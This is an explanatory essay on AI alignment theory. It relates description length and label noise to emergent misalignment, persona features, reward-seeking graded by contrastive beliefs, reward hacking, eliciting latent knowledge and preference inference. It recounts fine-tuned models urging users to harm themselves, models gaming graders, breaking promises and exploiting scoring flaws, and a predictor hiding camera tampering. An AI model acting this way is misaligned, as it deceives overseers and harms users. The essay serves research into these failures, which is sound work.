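Wentworth (2020) argues in *Alignment By Default* that a network trained only to predict may come to represent human values in a simple way, and uses trees as an analogy. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the trees, but picking them out would take much more work. Image networks, by contrast, often represent "tree" with a single unit or direction in their internal activity. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops details such as the position of each molecule. A predictor with limited capacity benefits from such summaries.

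Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values this simply, but has since limited the claim to the things people value and remains unsure whether values themselves are a natural abstraction.

Conditional complexity makes the argument more precise. Let $c$ be a concept and $W$ everything the model already knows. Then

$$K(c \mid W) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p, W) = c\,\}$$

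is the length of the shortest program $p$ that produces $c$ on a universal machine $U$ that can also read $W$. A program is free to ignore $W$, so $K(c \mid W)$ is never much larger than $K(c)$. It can be far smaller. Up to a small term,

$$K(c) \le K(W) + K(c \mid W)$$

so a concept can take 10,000 bits from scratch and only 200 once $W$ is available. Like ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is not computable.

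A model learns much of $W$ by predicting human text, before it sees any labels. People constantly write about what they want, what they regret and who lied to whom, so a model that represents these things predicts text better. Suppose that a representation of what people approve of takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves a millionth of a bit per token. By the crossover formula, the savings match that length after 10 billion tokens, and large models train on trillions. Labels that people provide later only have to supply the remaining $K(c \mid W)$ bits. However, a distinction that no writer has ever needed saves no bits, so the model has no reason to learn it before it sees the labels.

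Before large language models existed, Arbital suggested that a program for working out human values from evidence could be much shorter than a direct description of those values. Barnett (2023) quotes the passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

### What prior knowledge saves in labels

The bound for finite classes of functions converts these lengths into numbers of examples. It gives $(K \ln 2 + \ln 20)/0.01$ labels for learning a concept of $K$ bits with an error of at most 1% and 95% confidence. The last column of the table shows Rivest's average minimum, which assumes one bit per yes-or-no label.

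| Cost of the concept | Labels that guarantee 1% error | Fewest labels that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits, from scratch | about 693,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 bits, given prior knowledge | about 14,200 | 200 |

In this example, prior knowledge cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about 50. The guarantee still holds after pretraining, as long as pretraining doesn't use the labels.

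An average error of 1% may not be good enough if values are as fragile as Arbital suggests, because that 1% could include every situation in which a mistake would be catastrophic. If none of the labelled cases depend on 50 of the 1,000 bytes, the model can't learn those bytes from the labels, regardless of its earlier training.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

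The training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as writing insecure code, and a broad one, such as acting maliciously. The narrow rule would seem shorter to describe from scratch, since malice covers so many kinds of behaviour. The model moved towards the broad rule anyway, which suggests that pretraining had already made that rule easy to learn.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in each subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training responded similarly, so the effect is not just a loss of that training.

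Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, giving it a score for each answer instead of a bad answer to copy. It too became broadly misaligned when the scores rewarded incorrect answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

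They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of its 2.1 million features, they found ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening one they called the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Specifying one of the 2.1 million features takes about 21 bits, so specifying all ten takes about 210. This is close to the 200 bits in the example above, though it leaves out the strength of each feature and assumes the model already has the autoencoder's list.

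Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the broad solution with a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to learn by measures of efficiency and stability. Varma and colleagues used efficiency to explain why networks switch from a memorised list to a general rule, and solutions that stay stable when disturbed tend to have a low learning coefficient. The finding therefore fits a preference for simple solutions, although neither measure is a count of bits.

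Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule to try to reach a narrower solution. No schedule gave a clearly less misaligned model at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly ($R^2$ between 0.2 and 0.5), as one would expect if prior knowledge shapes how the training generalises. But all the schedules may have led to the same solution, so the experiment doesn't rule out a narrower one.

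### Replications and counter-evidence

The effect has held up well. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and computer security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers from the same fields. In the largest model, strengthening one feature without any harmful training produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never produced misaligned answers.

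It is less clear that the models learn a single concept of malice. In one model, three features each produced a different kind of misalignment: dreams of world domination, rigid views on how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on eight kinds of bad behaviour after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Several related concepts could still take few bits to describe, but they would take more than a single concept.

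Some broad misalignment also arises without any malicious examples. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that a model trained only on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent responses, and that training on scatological preferences produced a rate of 4.5%. Another team found a similar rate, 4.0%, after training on insecure code, so a low rate is poor evidence that a model has learned a general concept of malice. The rates of 17% to 35% after training on harmful advice are harder to explain without such a concept.

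Human-written data give mixed results. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. This may be because the answers show the assistant itself behaving like a villain, whereas the stories teach only that villains exist. Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with human answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most upvoted ones, but a learned concept of malice would not explain why the upvoted answers had any effect.

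The evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse needs similar care. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign it, and later risky training had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They did not repeat the OpenAI experiment, but their result shows that a change in a surface feature can look like a change in values.

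Many studies also measure misalignment with fewer than ten questions, and their results depend on which model grades the answers and where the researchers set the threshold. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items and compared most of their models with controls trained on good answers to the same questions. The controls showed almost no misalignment. However, the team trained each model only once on each dataset, and they say the reason for the broad effect is still contested.

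### Having a concept and acting on it

GPT-4o already had the toxic persona feature before fine-tuning, yet it normally behaved like an ordinary assistant. So a network can represent a concept easily without that concept determining its behaviour. Fine-tuning changed which features influenced the answers, but training on good behaviour is not guaranteed to make an accurate concept of human values determine them. Malice may also be easier to train into a network than good conduct, since fiction is full of recognisable villains, while good conduct depends on many distinctions that a villain can ignore.

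Yudkowsky has long separated what an AI knows from what it wants. In a later reply to critics, he guesses that human values might take a few tens of thousands of bits. He insists that these bits have to enter an AI's preferences, and that a very capable AI would know them either way. The essay on wishes was about how much information the preferences need, not how hard it is to supply, so entering the bits might be as easy as answering thousands of yes-or-no questions.

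Barnett accepts the distinction but thinks the evidence still matters. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and it generally did what users meant. Barnett thinks this suggests that a usable description of human values is easier to obtain than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had implied, even if GPT-4 doesn't care about those values. A low $K(c \mid W)$ supports Barnett on this point but leaves open whether an AI will act on the description.

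Yudkowsky explains this doubt in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of arguments published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It argues that gradient descent corrects a model's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that matches the training signal in every tested case and differs elsewhere, because such a goal produces no error. Wentworth also saw instilling the right goal as the harder step, giving only a 10% to 20% chance that further training would make a network act on human values even if the network already represented them simply, and about a 10% chance that the whole path would work.

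The number of bits a concept needs also depends on whose knowledge $W$ describes. Two concepts that seem equally natural to a person may need very different numbers of bits in a network, much as copying a binary number is simple for a programmer but hard for a fully connected network. Vetter and colleagues saw a sign of this mismatch when they strengthened features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation or other harmful behaviour. Only about a fifth of these features made a model misaligned.

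## When different concepts fit the same labels

A network can represent the intended concept using little of its capacity and still act on a different one that gives the same answers in training. Shortcuts such as the watery background usually fail on some photographs, so enough data of the same kind can train the network not to rely on them. More data can't help when two concepts agree on every label. It can do harm when the labels contain predictable mistakes, because the concept that best predicts the labels then differs from the one the labellers had in mind.

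### Ties that more data cannot break

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Getting the coin and running right earned the same reward in every training level.

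If "run right" takes 200 bits and "get the coin" takes 230, the shorter rule stays about a billion ($2^{30}$) times as probable as the longer one after any number of levels that fit both rules. With perfectly reliable rewards, one level with the coin on the left would rule out "run right". If 5% of rewards were wrong at random, each level with the coin on the left would shift the odds towards "get the coin" by 3.8 bits on average, so about eight of them would cancel the 30-bit lead.

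### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Attempts to infer what people want from what they do run into a tie of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as a policy $\pi$, which gives an action for every situation. They explain it with two parts. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair explains the behaviour if

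$$p(R) = \pi$$

An AI meant to help the person needs to know their reward function $R$, but it can observe only their policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. They do this in one line, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

Take a woman who always drinks tea and never coffee. The table gives five explanations of her behaviour.

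| Planner | Reward | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible but fallible | Higher for tea | She likes tea and usually gets what she likes |
| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |
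| The sensible planner in reverse | The negative of the first reward | She hates tea and pursues the opposite of what she wants |

All five explanations predict the same actions in every situation, including those nobody has observed, but what a helpful AI should do depends on which one is right. If the first is right, it should make her tea and warn her of mistakes, whereas if the last is right, it should take the tea away.

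Other ambiguities in this field are milder. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences in the same order, and observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments resolves most of the other ambiguities. More observation can't help here, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows the person's whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret (the value it loses compared with the best policy) at least half the largest regret possible.

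### Why the simplest pairs include absurd ones

A preference for short descriptions usually gets around no-free-lunch results, but not this one. Running a planner on a reward function takes only a short instruction, so any pair that explains the behaviour also provides a description of $\pi$ that is hardly longer. Another short instruction turns $\pi$ into the planner that ignores its reward, written $p_\pi$. Together, these steps give

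$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair $(p, R)$, where $c$ covers the two instructions. The explanation that she wants nothing is therefore within $c$ bits of the shortest one, and so are the two that follow it in the table. The fifth explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, so its length is also within $c$ bits of the first one's. Simplicity therefore hardly separates what a person wants from its exact opposite.

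However, even a difference of a few bits can matter, since each bit doubles the odds. The theorem shows that the absurd pairs are nearly as short as possible, but not that they are more probable than the sensible one. They are more probable only if the sensible pair is much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is, but call this a conjecture.

They mainly argue that a sensible pair has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this bias is in each person, while an absurd pair only has to reproduce the behaviour. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may give different answers at different times.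 Any account of someone's wishes therefore contains choices that the behaviour does not determine. If those choices took 1,000 bits to describe, the sensible pair would be less probable than the absurd ones by a factor of roughly $2^{1000}$.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. If running time counts as well as length, a planner that ignores its reward still takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the second, third and fourth explanations, but one could then build a new absurd pair by using one of those explanations in some situations and another in the rest.

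### Assumptions and evidence from inside the agent

People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. One such assumption might be that people choose well apart from random errors. Many methods assume this, but human errors are often systematic, so these methods will treat a repeated error as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few better assumptions would make it possible to infer the rest from data.

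People's statements about their wishes are also evidence, but speech is itself behaviour, so a learner can use it only by assuming that people often mean what they say. A language model may learn such assumptions from human text. The sensible pair could then have a short description given what the model already knows. The absurd pairs would still be within $c$ bits of it, but if $c$ were 30, the sensible pair could be up to a billion times as probable. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning preferences in practice if the learner starts with the right knowledge.

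Another way to break the tie is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. If she calls because she estimates from her cards that she will probably win, she wants the money. If she calls because she judges from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, she wants Bob to win. An observer can tell these motives apart this way only after working out what the quantities in Alice's computation stand for, which is difficult in a brain or a neural network.

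### Learning the labellers' mistakes

Suppose people mark statements as true or false and get 5% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, no rule can predict them. The best one gives the true answer a probability of 0.95, and encoding the labels then takes

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.286$$

bits per label. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a longer rule can predict them and save those bits. For example, the labellers might accept every false statement written in a confident tone. If the pattern takes 1,000 bits to describe, the crossover point is 1,000 / 0.286, or about 3,500 labels. After 100,000 labels, the rule that includes the mistakes is ahead by about 27,600 bits.

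| Labels that are wrong | Bits saved per label | Labels needed to justify a 1,000-bit model of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.722 | 1,400 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 87,700 |

A pretrained model may reach this point much sooner. If its knowledge of how people go wrong reduces the description of the pattern to 50 bits, about 175 labels are enough at a 5% error rate. A test set labelled by the same people would not reveal the problem either, because a truthful model would score 95% on it and a model that copied their mistakes would score 100%.

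### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a network that predicts what cameras will show. People use its predictions to choose plans with good results. Some plans might involve tampering with the cameras so that the pictures look fine whatever happens. The network's internal activity may represent the tampering even though the predicted pictures don't show it.

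To extract this information, one could train a reporter, another network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. People would watch the videos and supply the training answers. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts into words the predictor's information about what happened. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever the video shows people what really happened. If the training set includes a video that fooled the people who labelled it, only the human simulator matches the label.

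Careful labelling can at best make the intended concept fit the labels as well as a rival concept does. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that, for chatbots, even a list of answers with no mistakes doesn't favour telling the truth over telling questioners what they think is true.

The result would then depend on the prior, and it is unclear which reporter the prior favours. The human simulator needs a model of people, while the direct translator needs a way to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, which could be long if the two sets of concepts are very different. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, ran a contest for ways to favour the direct translator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only what a person could see. The Center's *ELK prize results* gives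 a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers, picks one of the situations that a viewer would consider possible, and answers as if it were real. Its answers would depend on the internal state without being any more truthful. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this version is too.

### Siding with the grader

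In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes highly scored behaviour more common. The grader may be another model or a program that runs tests. The rule "do whatever the grader rewards" then represents the labeller, which here is the grader, instead of the task. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. In one of their examples, a model told to give a random odd number answered 4 when stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

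To measure this tendency, the researchers changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy of a model read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to process lists in the programming language Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. Its preference had to conflict with the grader's, because a model that had only read that graders like comprehensions might use them after inferring that users like them too.

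If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where the subscripts show which style each is said to prefer. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. The gaps between other authorities stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general. The late stage's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without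 it. Its choice to keep or break the promise depended on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task by any means.

As a check, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap grew much less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research also thought had learned the habit less strongly. Since even the original gpt-oss-120b had a gap, changes in the gap are more informative than a single value.

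The o3 result comes from one training run without the safety training that normally follows. It also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking by this measure, but the two results don't show which difference between the models or their training explains the different outcomes.

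### Varied training favours general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

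If 100,000 training episodes are split evenly across ten environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets at most 10,000 chances of a reward. With 1,000 environments, it gets at most 100. A strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking, gets 100,000 either way. It can also be shorter to describe. If each special habit takes 50 bits and reward-seeking takes 2,000, the collection of habits is longer once there are more than 40 environments. The same trade-off led small transformers to learn a general rule when they trained on many tasks.

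The essay *Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts with a low probability, it dominates by the end of training if there is enough variety. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a fixed factor.

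But "do what the user wants" also works in every environment, as long as the grader rewards it. Variety favours both strategies over narrow habits, but doesn't favour one over the other. There may also be more than two candidates. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because they compare stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

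### Training on cases where the candidates disagree

Moving the coin would have solved the problem in the game, but only because someone could think of the wrong rule and build a level that exposed it. In reinforcement learning, a few such levels may not be enough, because the model also has to try the right action before training can reward it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied games in which a familiar key usually worked but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions in the data the models had learned from, nine of ten runs with one training setup learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning made the models favour the key even more and did more harm than good.

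It is harder to find cases that distinguish a human simulator from a truthful reporter, because they are the ones that fool people. Researchers could tamper with a camera themselves and label the video with what they know happened. Those labels would count against a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but one that simulates the better-informed researchers would still fit every label.

Reward-seeking is even harder to rule out this way. A reward-seeking model with accurate beliefs about the grader takes the intended action when the grader rewards it, and scores higher than a model that does what its designers intended when the grader rewards something else. So no scored example can favour the intended motive on fit alone. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what graders reward.

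Cases where the concepts differ can still be useful as tests, if the score does not feed back into training. The grader gap is one such test. According to the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the same approach could measure other traits that are hard to study because models recognise when they are being evaluated.

### Better labels

Reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the crossover point in the example from 3,500 labels to nearly 88,000. This is a large improvement for a small project, but not for one that uses millions of labels. If three people label each statement independently, a majority vote cuts a 5% error rate to about 0.7%. If a confident tone misleads all three on the same statements, the rate stays at 5%. These shared mistakes are also the easiest for a model to predict.

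Fixing flaws in the grader has a similar benefit in reinforcement learning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found that models became broadly misaligned after they learned to exploit flaws in real coding environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in that study: preventing the exploits, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it no longer implies bad intentions.

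### Stronger priors from pretraining

When labels can't separate two motives, the model's starting preferences matter most. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares reinforcement learning to Bayesian updating, with a prior over patterns of thought. The research group Geodesic therefore concentrates on the state of a model just before reinforcement learning. Its toy model illustrates "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which training strengthens what is already common. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* presents it as an opportunity that training determines motives less tightly than actions, since a model might keep good motives even in an environment that rewards some bad behaviour.

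How much a better prior helps depends on how many of the labels are predictably wrong. Suppose pretraining gives the intended concept a total lead of 1,000 bits over a model of the labellers. If no labels are predictably wrong, the lead lasts no matter how many labels there are. If 5% are, the lead is gone after about 3,500 labels. Improving both the prior and the labels therefore helps more than improving either alone.

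Developers can also train good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. OpenAI reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including areas outside the training data and under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with their own data, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

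These results show that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations used in training, much as malicious behaviour does in emergent misalignment. They don't show which motive produced it, because a reward-seeking model that recognised the benchmarks could score just as well. Measuring the grader gap before and after such training would test the motive more directly.
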